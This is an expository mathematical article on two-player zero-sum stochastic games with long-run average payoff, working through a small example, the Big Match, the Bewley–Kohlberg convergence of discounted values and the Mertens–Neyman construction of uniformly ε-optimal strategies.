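# Zero-sum stochastic games with long-run average payoff: when a value and optimal pure stationary strategies exist, and how to compute them

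## The game, the strategies and the long-run average payoff

In a stochastic game, players act in stages, and at each stage the game is in one of several states. Their actions determine the current reward and the probabilities of the next state, so each player must weigh an action's immediate reward against where it is likely to lead. The zero-sum version has two players, and each player's gain equals the other's loss. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille describe it in *Stochastic games* (2015) as the first general dynamic model of a game. Game theorists, operations researchers and theoretical computer scientists have since studied it, often using different names for the same thing.

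In Shapley's games, every stage carried some chance that play would stop, so the players could add up their rewards. Gillette (1957) removed the chance of stopping. Play then goes on forever and the sum of the rewards usually diverges, so the natural payoff is the average reward per stage. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, dates the theory of these average-payoff games to Gillette's paper.

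### Writing a game down

The two players are Max, who receives the reward, and Min, who pays it. In Vrieze's formulation a finite game consists of five things:

- a finite set $S$ of states;
- for each state $s$, a finite set $A(s)$ of actions for Max;
- for each state $s$, a finite set $B(s)$ of actions for Min;
- a reward $r(s,a,b)$, the amount Min pays Max when they choose $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ (a negative number means that Max pays);
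- transition probabilities $p(t\mid s,a,b)$, the chance that the next state is $t$.

At each stage, both players know the current state and choose their actions simultaneously, possibly at random. Min then pays Max the reward, and the game moves to a randomly chosen next state. Both players see the actions and the new state, and remember everything they have observed. Rewards and transitions depend on the past only through the current state, so if an earlier action affects the current reward, the state has to include that action.

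Much of the theory concerns games in which at most one player has a choice of action in each state. Bakshi and Sinha (2023), in *On Zero-Sum Two Person Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, call these perfect-information games. They define them as games whose states split into two groups, where Min has only one action in each state of the first group and Max has only one in each state of the second. The name is a little misleading, since both players see the whole past in every game described here. "Turn-based", the usual term in computer science, is clearer because these games differ from the others in having no simultaneous choices.

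If Min has only one action in every state, the game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of one person controlling a random system. Hoffman and Karp (1966) call such a player a dummy in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*. If Max also has only one action in every state, the states follow a Markov chain. Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* develops the theory from chains to MDPs to games, because many proofs about games are elaborations of proofs about MDPs.

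A small perfect-information game will serve as the running example:

| State | Who chooses | Action | Reward to Max | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Max | stay | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Max | go | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | Min | back | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Min | wait | 1 | 1 or 2, with probability 1/2 each |

Max wants to collect the payoff of 8 as often as possible, but collecting it gives Min control of the system. Min can return control immediately with a payoff of 0, or accept a payoff of 1 per stage for a chance of keeping control.

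### Strategies

A history is the record of states and actions up to the present stage, including the present state. A strategy assigns to every possible history a probability distribution over the actions available to the player. In the running example, Max could toss a coin if Min has waited on more than half of the past visits to state 2, and go otherwise. A player could instead randomise once, before play begins, over complete non-random plans. Renault (2019) notes in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* that, by Aumann's version of a theorem of Kuhn, the two ways of randomising can produce the same probability distributions over plays.

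Simpler classes of strategy restrict what a player's choice may depend on. In a Markov strategy, the choice depends only on the current state and the stage number. In a stationary strategy, it depends only on the current state, so the player uses the same probability distribution over actions at every visit to that state. A pure strategy involves no randomisation. A pure stationary strategy therefore fixes one action per state, and a player has only finitely many of them. In the running example, each player has two. The number grows quickly (20 states with 3 actions each give about 3.5 billion) but remains finite, whereas the set of all strategies is uncountable and its members may need unlimited memory.

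### Why the average needs a lower or an upper limit

Fix a starting state $s$, a strategy $\pi$ for Max and a strategy $\sigma$ for Min, and let $r_n$ be the random reward at stage $n$. The average reward over the first $N$ stages is well defined, but it may not converge as $N$ goes to infinity.

To see this, take a single player who can earn 1 or 0 at each stage, and who earns 1 from stage $(2n)!$ up to the stage before $(2n+1)!$, then 0 until the stage before $(2n+2)!$, and so on for every $n$. Each block is so much longer than everything before it that it swamps the average. The average climbs close to 1, sinks close to 0, and repeats this for ever. Some convention has to say what such a stream is worth. The usual one, which Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (2002) state compactly in *Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games*, is to credit Max with the lower limit:

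$$\gamma_s(\pi,\sigma)=\liminf_{N\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\pi\sigma}\left[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\right].$$

The lower limit (lim inf) of the averages is the smallest value they come arbitrarily close to infinitely often, and the upper limit (lim sup) is the largest such value. The quantity $\gamma_s(\pi,\sigma)$ is the limiting average payoff.

Other conventions can give different values. In an example by Neyman, a fair coin decides which of two opposite block schedules a player follows. At every stage after the first, exactly one of the two schedules gives a reward of 1, so the expected reward is 1/2 and the formula above gives 1/2. But on every play the average reward repeatedly falls back towards 0, so taking the lower limit before the expectation gives 0.

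The two players' payoffs must also sum to zero. If Max's payoff is the lower limit of Max's average receipts, then Min's payoff must be minus that number, which is the upper limit of Min's own average receipts. Vrieze shows that if both players used the upper limit, they could gain by cooperating, even though every payment is a transfer from one to the other. Suppose that Max earns 1 when both choose their first action and loses 1 when both choose their second, and that they switch together after longer and longer blocks. Max's average then swings between 1 and −1, as does Min's, so both players' upper limits are 1.

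In practice, the choice of definition matters less than it does in these examples. Vrieze reports that, for finite games, Mertens and Neyman (1981) found strategies that are nearly optimal under every reasonable definition of the average at once. And when both players use stationary strategies, the averages converge, so all the definitions agree.

### The payoff of a stationary pair

Suppose Max plays the stationary strategy $f$ and Min plays the stationary strategy $g$. Averaging over the players' coin tosses gives a transition matrix $P$, whose entry $(s,t)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $t$ in one stage, and a vector $r$ holding the expected one-stage reward in each state. The expected reward at stage $n$, one entry per starting state, is $P^{n-1}r$. So the average over $N$ stages is

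$$\frac1N\left(I+P+P^2+\dots+P^{N-1}\right)r .$$

The powers $P^n$ need not converge. If Max goes and Min returns the system at once, the two states of the running example alternate for ever, and so do the powers of $P$. Their averages always converge, however, to a matrix $Q$ that goes by the name of the Cesàro limit of $P$. The entry $Q(s,t)$ is the long-run fraction of time that the system spends in $t$ when it starts in $s$. The payoff is then

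$$\gamma(f,g)=Q\,r .$$

Neyman adds that $I+P+\dots+P^{N-1}-NQ$ stays bounded as $N$ grows, so the average over $N$ stages differs from its limit by at most a constant divided by $N$.

Computing $Q$ by hand starts with finding the recurrent classes, which are groups of states that the chain never leaves once it has entered and within which it can get from any state to any other. For each class, the long-run fractions of time spent in its states form the probability vector $\mu$ on the class that solves $\mu P=\mu$. All states of the class have the same payoff, $\sum_t \mu(t)\,r(t)$. The remaining states are transient, so the chain eventually leaves them for good. The payoff from a transient state is the average of the class payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of ending up in each class.

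In the running example there are four pairs of pure stationary strategies.

If Max stays, state 1 is a recurrent class by itself and gives a payoff of 1 per stage. From state 2, Min can delay reaching state 1 by one stage with "back" or by two on average with "wait". A finite delay does not change the long-run average, so the payoff is 1 against either reply.

If Max goes and Min plays "back", the rewards run 8, 0, 8, 0 and so on, and the average is 4.

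If Max goes and Min plays "wait", the system always moves from state 1 to state 2, and from state 2 it returns with probability $\tfrac12$. The fractions of time spent in each state satisfy $\mu(1)=\tfrac12\mu(2)$, which gives $\mu(1)=1/3$ and $\mu(2)=2/3$. The payoff is $\tfrac13\cdot 8+\tfrac23\cdot 1=10/3$.

| | back | wait |
|---|---|---|
| **stay** | 1 | 1 |
| **go** | 4 | 10/3 |

So paying 1 at each visit to state 2 is better for Min than paying nothing, because it keeps the system away from the state where Max earns 8.

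The bottom right entry is a saddle point because it is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. If the players had only these strategies, neither could do better by switching alone from the pair "go" and "wait". But they have far more strategies, and the table alone does not show whether Max could beat "wait" with a strategy that depends on the history.

### Value and optimal strategies

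A strategy $\pi$ of Max guarantees the amount $\inf_\sigma \gamma_s(\pi,\sigma)$, the worst that any strategy of Min can do to it. The most that Max can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, is the supremum of this over $\pi$. In the same way Min can hold Max down to $\inf_\sigma\sup_\pi\gamma_s(\pi,\sigma)$, or arbitrarily close to it. Max's figure can never exceed Min's. The game has a value $v(s)$ from state $s$ if they coincide:

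$$\sup_\pi\inf_\sigma \gamma_s(\pi,\sigma)=v(s)=\inf_\sigma\sup_\pi\gamma_s(\pi,\sigma).$$

Finite games always have one, though the proof is hard and came only around 1980.

For $\varepsilon>0$, a strategy of Max is $\varepsilon$-optimal if it guarantees at least $v(s)-\varepsilon$ from every starting state $s$, and a strategy of Min is $\varepsilon$-optimal if it holds Max to at most $v(s)+\varepsilon$ from every $s$. An optimal strategy satisfies the corresponding condition with $\varepsilon=0$. If the value exists, then $\varepsilon$-optimal strategies exist for every $\varepsilon>0$ by the definitions of supremum and infimum, but optimal strategies may not exist.

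There is a convenient way of establishing a value without computing any supremum. Suppose someone produces a vector $v$ and two strategies $\pi^*$ and $\sigma^*$ such that

$$\gamma_s(\pi,\sigma^*)\ \le\ v(s)\ \le\ \gamma_s(\pi^*,\sigma)\qquad\text{for all } s,\ \pi,\ \sigma .$$

Then $v$ is the value and both strategies are optimal. This is the saddle-point condition again, but it now ranges over all strategies, so it is much stricter than a comparison of four numbers.

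### The discounted game and Shapley's equation

The discounted game has the same states, actions and strategies, and only the payoff is different. For a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, Max receives

$$(1-\beta)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\beta^{\,n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\pi\sigma}[r_n].$$

The factor $1-\beta$ makes the weights sum to 1, so the payoff is a weighted average of the stage rewards and is directly comparable with the long-run average. Conventions differ, which can cause errors when combining results. Renault writes $\lambda$ for $1-\beta$ and calls $\lambda$ the discount factor. Vrieze uses an interest rate $\alpha$ with $\beta=1/(1+\alpha)$ and omits the factor $1-\beta$, so Vrieze's values are larger by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$. In Shapley's stopping games, if play continues with probability $\beta$ after every stage, whatever the players do, the expected total reward is the discounted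 sum without the factor $1-\beta$.

Shapley's idea was to collapse the infinite game into one small matrix game per state. Suppose that the value $v(t)$ from every possible next state were already known. Then in state $s$ the players would in effect be playing a single round of the matrix game whose entry for the actions $a$ and $b$ is today's reward plus the value of tomorrow's position, suitably weighted. Write Val for the value of a matrix game in which both players may randomise. The value of the discounted game has to satisfy

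$$v(s)=\operatorname*{Val}_{a,b}\left[(1-\beta)\,r(s,a,b)+\beta\sum_{t\in S}p(t\mid s,a,b)\,v(t)\right]\qquad\text{for every } s .$$

This system has exactly one solution. Changing every entry of a matrix by at most $d$ changes its value by at most $d$, so if two guesses for $v$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, the right-hand sides differ by at most $\beta d$. Each substitution therefore multiplies the error by at most $\beta$, and repeated substitution converges to the same $v$ from any starting guess.

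The solution $v$ is the value of the discounted game. Suppose that in each state Max plays an optimal mixed action of that state's matrix. Then, whatever Min does, the expected value of $(1-\beta)r_n+\beta v(s_{n+1})$ is at least $v(s_n)$, where $s_n$ is the state at stage $n$. When we multiply this inequality by $\beta^{n-1}$ and sum over all stages, all the terms in $v$ cancel except the first, so Max's expected discounted payoff is at least $v(s_1)$. By the same argument with the inequality reversed, Min can keep this payoff to at most $v(s_1)$. So every discounted game has a value, and both players have optimal stationary strategies.

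Optimal stationary strategies in the discounted game need not be pure. In one of Renault's examples, only one state is non-absorbing. If both players choose their first action there, Max gets 0 and the game stays in that state. If both choose their second, Max gets 0 for ever. Otherwise Max gets 1 for ever. With discount factor $\beta$, Shapley's equation is $v=1/(2-\beta v)$, so $v=1/(1+\sqrt{1-\beta})$. Both players have to randomise, and at $\beta=1/2$ the value is irrational (about 0.586) even though every number in the description of the game is rational.

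Perfect-information games avoid this. Each matrix has only one row or one column, so Val is just a minimum or a maximum, and a pure action attains it. For the running example the equations read

$$v(1)=\max\{(1-\beta)+\beta v(1),\ 8(1-\beta)+\beta v(2)\},$$
$$v(2)=\min\{\beta v(1),\ (1-\beta)+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(v(1)+v(2))\}.$$

Trying "go" and "wait" gives $v(1)=(16-6\beta)/(2+\beta)$ and $v(2)=(2+8\beta)/(2+\beta)$. These satisfy both equations exactly when $\beta\ge 1/3$. For smaller $\beta$, Min switches to "back", because saving 1 today matters more to an impatient Min than postponing the next 8. At $\beta=0.9$ the values are about 3.66 and 3.17, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 both tend to 10/3, the saddle-point value in the table of averages.

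Setting $\beta=1$ in Shapley's equation does not give the value of the average-payoff game. The reward drops out, the factor that shrank the errors becomes 1, and any vector with equal entries is a solution. The average-payoff game instead requires a pair of equations, with a second unknown that measures the transient advantage of starting in one state over another.

### Two facts about one-player problems

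Most of what follows from here on leans on two results about MDPs.

The first is that a finite MDP with average payoff has an optimal strategy that is pure and stationary, and the same strategy is optimal from every starting state. Blackwell (1962) supplied the central argument, and Neyman gives a full proof. It goes by way of discounting. A pure stationary strategy with transition matrix $P$ and reward vector $r$ has discounted payoff $(1-\beta)(I-\beta P)^{-1}r$, and each entry of this vector is a ratio of two polynomials in $\beta$. Two such functions either coincide or cross only finitely often, and there are only finitely many pure stationary strategies to compare. So beyond some $\beta_0<1$ the ranking stops changing, and one strategy is optimal for every discount factor from $\beta_0$ up to 1. Such a strategy is called Blackwell-optimal. (If Max is known to go in the running example,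 Min faces an MDP of this kind, with a single change of ranking at $\beta=1/3$ and "wait" as the Blackwell-optimal strategy.)

Neyman then shows that a Blackwell-optimal strategy is also optimal for the long-run average. Over any number of stages, no other strategy collects more than a fixed constant $C$ extra in total, so the advantage per stage tends to 0 as the number of stages grows. The constant is needed because a player who knew when play would end could do slightly better in the last few stages. In the running example, Min would choose "back" at the last stage, to pay 0 instead of 1. The strategy's lower limit is, in expectation, at least as high as any other strategy's upper limit, so it is optimal whichever limit is used to score the average.

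The other fact concerns a player whose opponent uses a stationary strategy. If Min plays $g$, choosing $b$ in state $s$ with probability $g(b\mid s)$, then Max faces the MDP with rewards and transitions

$$\bar r(s,a)=\sum_b r(s,a,b)\,g(b\mid s),\qquad \bar p(t\mid s,a)=\sum_b p(t\mid s,a,b)\,g(b\mid s).$$

This needs proof because Max remembers Min's randomly chosen actions in the game, while the MDP does not record them, so Max might seem able to do better in the game. Vrieze proves that this extra memory does not help. Any strategy of Max can be replaced by one that depends only on the starting state, the current state and the stage number, with the same expected reward at every stage. This replacement is also available in the MDP. The proof works only if Min's behaviour does not depend on past actions. If it did, the state of Max's problem would have to include the history, and the problem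 would no longer be a finite MDP.

Together, the two facts imply that against any fixed stationary strategy, some pure stationary strategy does at least as well as every other strategy, so only finitely many strategies need to be compared. In the running example, if Min always waits, Max can earn at most 10/3 with any strategy, the larger number in the "wait" column. If Max always goes, Min cannot push the payoff below 10/3 with any strategy, the smaller number in the "go" row. The saddle-point condition therefore holds over all strategies, so the value is 10/3 from both states, and "go" and "wait" are optimal.

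In this example, every pair of pure stationary strategies leads to a single recurrent class (the game is unichain), so the starting state does not affect the long-run average payoff and one table is enough. In a multichain game, some pair leads to several recurrent classes, so each starting state has its own table. For one pair of pure stationary strategies to be optimal from every starting state, the same row and column must give a saddle point in every table.

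## Whether the value exists, and whether any strategy attains it

Every finite stochastic game with average payoff has a value, but in some games a player can only come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing it. The running example has both a value and optimal strategies. In the next example, Max has no optimal strategy, and it took eleven years to prove that the game has a value.

### The Big Match

Gillette's 1957 paper introduced this game. At each stage Min picks the number 0 or 1, and Max simultaneously decides whether to continue or to stop. If Max continues, Min pays the number picked and they play again. If Max stops, Min pays the other number at that stage and every later one.

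| | Min picks 0 | Min picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Max stops** | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |
| **Max continues** | 0, then play again | 1, then play again |

Max therefore wants to stop at a stage where Min picks 0. Stopping moves the game to one of two absorbing states, which it never leaves.

Min can hold Max to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every stage, because the expected reward at each stage is then 1/2 whatever Max does.

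It is harder to see what Max can guarantee, and the discounted game gives a misleading hint. Write $\lambda=1-\beta$, so that a small $\lambda$ means a patient player, and write $v_\lambda(s)$ for the discounted value. If the starting state is worth 1/2, the matrix in Shapley's equation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ \tfrac12(1-\lambda)&\tfrac12(1+\lambda)\end{pmatrix},$$

and its value is indeed 1/2, for every $\lambda$. Thuijsman, in *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, gives Max's only optimal stationary strategy, which is to stop with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. As $\lambda$ tends to 0, this strategy turns into "never stop". Against a player who never stops, Min picks 0 for ever and pays nothing.

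No other stationary strategy guarantees Max more than 0. If Max stops with the same positive probability at every stage, Min can pick 1 every time, and Max eventually stops and receives 0 forever.

Flesch and colleagues show that Max gains nothing by also letting the probability depend on the stage number. For any schedule of stopping probabilities, the chance that Max stops later than stage $N$ tends to 0 as $N$ grows, so Min can choose an $N$ for which it is at most $\varepsilon$. Min then picks 1 up to stage $N$ and 0 afterwards. If Max stops by stage $N$ or never stops, all rewards after stage $N$ are 0. Max can gain only by stopping after stage $N$, so Max's payoff is at most $\varepsilon$.

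### How Max can guarantee almost 1/2

All the strategies tried so far ignore what Min has done. In 1968 Blackwell and Ferguson found one that responds to it. Fix a positive integer $M$, and let $m$ be the number of past stages at which Min picked 1 minus the number at which Min picked 0. As long as play continues, Max stops with probability

$$\frac{1}{(m+M+1)^2}.$$

With $M=9$, Max's probability of stopping starts at 1/100. If Min has picked 1 ten more times than 0, Max has been collecting good rewards, and the probability falls to 1/400. If Min has picked 0 five more times than 1, the probability rises to 1/25, and if the difference reaches nine, Max stops for certain.

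Neither of the replies Min uses against a stationary strategy works against this one. If Min always picks 0, Max stops by stage $M+1$ and receives 1 from then on. If Min always picks 1, the stopping probabilities shrink so fast that, with probability $M/(M+1)$, Max never stops and receives 1 at every stage.

Renault proves that, against every strategy $\sigma$ of Min and for every number of stages $N$, this strategy $\pi_M$ satisfies

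$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_M\sigma}\left[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}r_n\right]\ \ge\ \frac{M}{2(M+1)}-\frac{M}{2N}.$$

The proof first replaces the rewards with fictitious ones. Max receives 1/2 at each stage before the stop, and the true reward from the stop onwards. Write $h(M)=M/(2(M+1))$. The claim is that the expected fictitious reward is at least $h(M)$ at every stage. After one stage without a stop, Max is playing the same strategy with a new parameter, which is $M-1$ if Min picked 0 and $M+1$ if Min picked 1. The claim is easy to check at the first stage, and it carries over from each stage to the next because of two identities:

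$$\frac{1}{(M+1)^2}+\left(1-\frac{1}{(M+1)^2}\right)h(M-1)=h(M),\qquad \left(1-\frac{1}{(M+1)^2}\right)h(M+1)=h(M).$$

The left-hand sides are the guarantees after Min picks 0 and after Min picks 1. They are equal, so Min gains nothing by choosing one number over the other, which is why the stopping probability contains a square.

The last step is to compare the fictitious rewards with the true ones. Until Max stops, $m$ never falls below $-M$, so Min has picked 0 at most $M$ more times than 1. Max's true total before the stop is therefore at most $M/2$ less than an average of 1/2 per stage would give. Dividing this shortfall by $N$ stages gives the term $M/(2N)$.

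In the long run, Max guarantees an average payoff within $1/(2(M+1))$ of 1/2. With $M=49$, for instance, Max guarantees 0.49 in the long run and at least 0.485 when the game lasts 4,900 stages or more. Since Min can hold Max to 1/2, the value of the Big Match is 1/2.

### Why Max cannot guarantee exactly 1/2

Take any strategy of Max, and suppose that Min always picks 0. If Max then stops with probability 0, Max's payoff is 0. Otherwise, there is a first stage at which Max stops with some probability $p>0$. Min can pick 0 before that stage, 1 at that stage, and toss a fair coin at every later stage. Max then receives 0 forever with probability $p$ and 1/2 on average otherwise, so the expected payoff is $(1-p)/2$, which is less than 1/2. Max therefore has no optimal strategy, even with unlimited memory, whereas Min can play optimally by tossing a fair coin at every stage.

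Flesch and colleagues state a general theorem that gives the same conclusion. If a player in a finite game has an optimal strategy of any kind, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ that player also has a stationary $\varepsilon$-optimal strategy. In the Big Match, Max has no stationary strategy that guarantees more than 0.

Renault's example from the previous section shows that the converse of the theorem is false. In that game, the stage reward is 0 until someone chooses the second action. Max then gets 1 for ever if only one player chose it, and 0 for ever if both did. The value is 1, because Max guarantees $1-\varepsilon$ by choosing the second action with probability $\varepsilon$ at every stage. However, no strategy guarantees 1, because Min can choose the first action until the first stage at which Max gives the second action positive probability, and choose the second action at that stage.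 Max then gets 0 for ever with positive probability. If Max never gives the second action positive probability, the stage reward stays at 0.

### Discounted values converge

The Big Match has the same value, 1/2, in all its discounted versions and in the long run. For a general game, the natural candidate for the long-run value is the limit of the discounted values, if there is one. Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that there is. For each finite game there are a positive integer $q$, a number $\lambda_0>0$ and coefficients $c_k(s)$ such that

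$$v_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}c_k(s)\,\lambda^{k/q}\qquad\text{for } 0<\lambda<\lambda_0 .$$

This is a Puiseux series, which is a power series with fractional exponents that share a common denominator. As $\lambda$ tends to 0, the discounted value tends to $c_0(s)$.

The proof starts from the conditions for a solution of the discounted game. Suppose that in state $s$ Max chooses $a$ with probability $f(a\mid s)$ and Min chooses $b$ with probability $g(b\mid s)$. These strategies are optimal and $v$ is the value exactly when the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1, and

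$$\sum_a f(a\mid s)\Big[\lambda r(s,a,b)+(1-\lambda)\sum_t p(t\mid s,a,b)v(t)\Big]\ge v(s)\quad\text{for all } s,b,$$

together with the reverse inequality for $g$, for all $s$ and $a$. In a finite game this is a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities in $\lambda$, $f$, $g$ and $v$. Mathematicians call the set of solutions of such a list, or a union of finitely many such sets, semialgebraic.

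The next steps are from Neyman's *Real Algebraic Tools in Stochastic Games*. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, a semialgebraic set stays semialgebraic when some of its coordinates are dropped. Dropping all coordinates except $\lambda$ and $v(s)$ leaves the graph of $v_\lambda(s)$ as a function of $\lambda$. Since this graph is semialgebraic, $v_\lambda(s)$ satisfies a polynomial equation $P(\lambda,v_\lambda(s))=0$, where $P$ is not identically zero. Near $\lambda=0$, the solutions of such an equation are Puiseux series. The series for $v_\lambda(s)$ has no negative powers of $\lambda$, because the value lies between the smallest and the largest reward.

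The exponents affect how useful a discounted game is as an approximation. In the running example,

$$v_\lambda(1)=\frac{10+6\lambda}{3-\lambda}=\frac{10}{3}+\frac{28}{9}\lambda+\dots,$$

so at $\lambda=0.01$ the discounted value is within about 0.03 of its limit. In Renault's example the value is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt\lambda}=1-\sqrt\lambda+\lambda-\dots,$$

and at $\lambda=0.01$ it is still about 0.09 below its limit of 1. Convergence might be far slower in other games. Ziliotto (2014), in *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*, quotes a general lower bound on the first exponent that appears. For three states and three actions of Max, the bound is only 1/729, although games need not come anywhere near it.

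Vrieze's *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies* shows that if both players have optimal stationary strategies for the average payoff, the series has no powers of $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. If Max uses an optimal stationary strategy, Min faces an MDP, whose discounted value is a ratio of polynomials in $\lambda$ for small $\lambda$ and so differs from its limit by at most a constant times $\lambda$. This bounds $v_\lambda$ from below, and an optimal stationary strategy of Min bounds it from above in the same way. A term in $\sqrt\lambda$ therefore proves that at least one player has no optimal stationary strategy. A player may also lack one when the series has no such terms, as in the Big Match, whose series is the constant 1/2.

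One more consequence of the series matters for what follows. By differentiating it, Renault shows that for small $\lambda_1<\lambda_2$ the discounted value changes by at most

$$\int_{\lambda_1}^{\lambda_2}\psi(x)\,dx,\qquad \psi(x)=C\,x^{\frac1q-1},$$

in every state, for some constant $C$. The integral stays finite when $\lambda_1$ goes to 0. So as $\lambda$ decreases to 0, the total movement of the value, up and down, is finite.

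This also settles what happens in games with a known, large number of stages. Let $u_N$ be the vector of values of the $N$-stage average, and let $w_N$ be the discounted value for $\lambda=1/N$. Shapley's equations give

$$u_{N+1}=\frac{\Psi(Nu_N)}{N+1},\qquad w_{N+1}=\frac{\Psi(Nw_{N+1})}{N+1},$$

where $\Psi(u)(s)$ is the value of the matrix game with entries $r(s,a,b)+\sum_t p(t\mid s,a,b)u(t)$. Applying $\Psi$ to two vectors never increases the largest difference between them. If $e_N$ is the largest difference between $u_N$ and $w_N$, it follows that

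$$(N+1)e_{N+1}\le Ne_N+N\max_s|w_{N+1}(s)-w_N(s)|.$$

Adding up these inequalities bounds $e_{N+1}$ by an average of the numbers $n\max_s|w_{n+1}(s)-w_n(s)|$. This average tends to 0 because the changes $|w_{n+1}-w_n|$ have a finite sum. The $N$-stage values therefore converge to the same limit as the discounted values.

### One strategy for all long games

The limit $v(s)=c_0(s)$ is what a player can expect in a long game of known length. However, the optimal strategy may depend on that length, and an endless game has no last stage from which to plan backwards. In the Big Match with $N$ stages left, for instance, Max guarantees 1/2 by stopping with probability $1/(N+1)$, but this rule is undefined in an endless game.

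Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, announced a theorem that removes this difficulty, with a full proof in their 1981 paper. For every finite game and every $\varepsilon>0$ there are strategies $\pi_\varepsilon$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ and a number $N_0$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\pi_\varepsilon\sigma}\left[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N r_n\right]\ge v(s)-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\pi\sigma_\varepsilon}\left[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N r_n\right]\le v(s)+\varepsilon$$

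for all $N\ge N_0$, all starting states $s$ and all strategies $\pi$ and $\sigma$. Game theorists then call $v$ the uniform value. Letting $N$ go to infinity shows that $v$ is also the value for the limiting average payoff.

Here $N_0$ does not depend on the opponent's strategy. According to Mertens and Neyman, Monash independently announced a weaker result in 1979, in which the number of stages needed could depend on that strategy. Earlier proofs that the value exists covered only special classes, including perfect-information games and games with a single non-absorbing state (Kohlberg, 1974).

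To see what the strategy has to achieve, suppose first that Max keeps $\lambda$ fixed and plays an optimal action of the $\lambda$-discounted game in every state. Rearranging Shapley's equation gives, for each stage $n$ and whatever Min does,

$$\mathbb{E}[v_\lambda(s_{n+1})]-v_\lambda(s_n)\ \ge\ -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r_n-v_\lambda(s_{n+1})],$$

with expectations conditional on the past. Max's position, measured by $v_\lambda$, may get worse while Max is earning more than the position is worth, but the expected loss per stage is at most $\lambda$ times the expected surplus. If Min always picks 1 in the Big Match, Max earns 1 instead of 1/2 for about $1/\lambda$ stages, then stops and drops to a position worth 0. That is a fair exchange in the discounted game. In the long-run average, the good rewards of a finite period count for nothing, and the loss of position is permanent.

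If $v$ is the same from every state, moving between states cannot worsen Max's position. Vrieze observes that a discounted-optimal stationary strategy is then $\varepsilon$-optimal for the average payoff when $\lambda$ is small enough. When values differ between states, Mertens and Neyman make Max more patient as the surplus grows, so that Max loses less position for each further unit of surplus.

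Renault gives a version of the strategy in which Max updates $\lambda$ after every stage. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Max keeps a score $d_n$ and converts it to $\lambda_n$ through a decreasing function $D$ that goes to infinity at 0.

1. Choose a small $\lambda_1$ and start with the score $d_1=D(\lambda_1)$.
2. At stage $n$, play an optimal mixed action of the $\lambda_n$-discounted game in the current state.
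3. Observe the reward $r_n$ and the new state $s_{n+1}$, and update the score to
$$d_{n+1}=\max\{d_1,\ d_n+r_n-v_{\lambda_n}(s_{n+1})+4\varepsilon\}.$$
4. Take $\lambda_{n+1}$ to be the number with $D(\lambda_{n+1})=d_{n+1}$, and return to step 2.

Rewards above the value of the new position raise the score and make Max more patient. Poor rewards lower the score and make Max less patient, but never less patient than at the start.

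The function $D$ has to meet two demands that pull against each other. First, it must limit the total loss of position. When the score rises by a small amount, the expected loss is about $\lambda$ times that amount. If the score rises from $d_1$ to infinity, the losses add up to the area under the curve that gives $\lambda$ as a function of the score. This area is

$$\varphi(\lambda_1)=\int_0^{\lambda_1}D(y)\,dy-\lambda_1D(\lambda_1).$$

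So $D$ must have a finite integral near 0, and Max can then choose $\lambda_1$ small enough to make $\varphi(\lambda_1)<\varepsilon$.

Second, Max measures the position by $v_{\lambda_n}$, and this measure shifts whenever $\lambda_n$ changes. The function $D$ must be so steep near 0 that a one-stage change in the score moves $v_\lambda$ by at most $\varepsilon\lambda_n$. Renault's choice is

$$D(y)=\frac{12}{\varepsilon}\int_y^{\lambda_0}\frac{\psi(x)}{x}\,dx+\frac{1}{\sqrt y}.$$

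The first term supplies the steepness. Its integral from 0 to $\lambda_0$ is $\tfrac{12}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\lambda_0}\psi(x)\,dx$, which is finite because of Bewley and Kohlberg's series.

Now combine the position and the possible future losses into one quantity, $Z_n=v_{\lambda_n}(s_n)-\varphi(\lambda_n)$. The bonus of $4\varepsilon$ in the score more than covers the approximation errors, and the result is

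$$\mathbb{E}[Z_{n+1}-Z_n\mid\text{past}]\ \ge\ 2\varepsilon\lambda_n .$$

It follows that at every stage the expected value of $v_{\lambda_n}(s_n)$ is at least $v_{\lambda_1}(s_1)-\varepsilon$, so Max's position hardly deteriorates. Also, since $Z_n$ never exceeds 1, the expected sum of all the $\lambda_n$ is at most $1/\varepsilon$. The score is therefore at its minimum $d_1$ for at most $1/(\varepsilon\lambda_1)$ stages in expectation.

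The rewards can be recovered from the score. Whenever the score is above its minimum after the update,

$$r_n=v_{\lambda_n}(s_{n+1})+(d_{n+1}-d_n)-4\varepsilon,$$

and when it is at the minimum, the reward is at most 1 lower than this. Over $N$ stages the changes in score add up to at least 0, because the score never ends below $d_1$. The values of the positions average almost $v(s_1)$, and the stages at the minimum cost at most $1/(\varepsilon\lambda_1N)$ per stage. The expected average reward is thus at least $v(s_1)-8\varepsilon$ once $N$ is large enough. How large depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda_1$ but not on Min's strategy. The same construction with the roles exchanged works for Min.

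In the Big Match this recipe comes close to the strategy of Blackwell and Ferguson. The discounted value does not change with $\lambda$, so $\psi$ can be 0 and $D(y)=1/\sqrt y$. The score $d$ then corresponds to $\lambda=1/d^2$, and Max stops with probability

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}=\frac{1}{d^2+1}.$$

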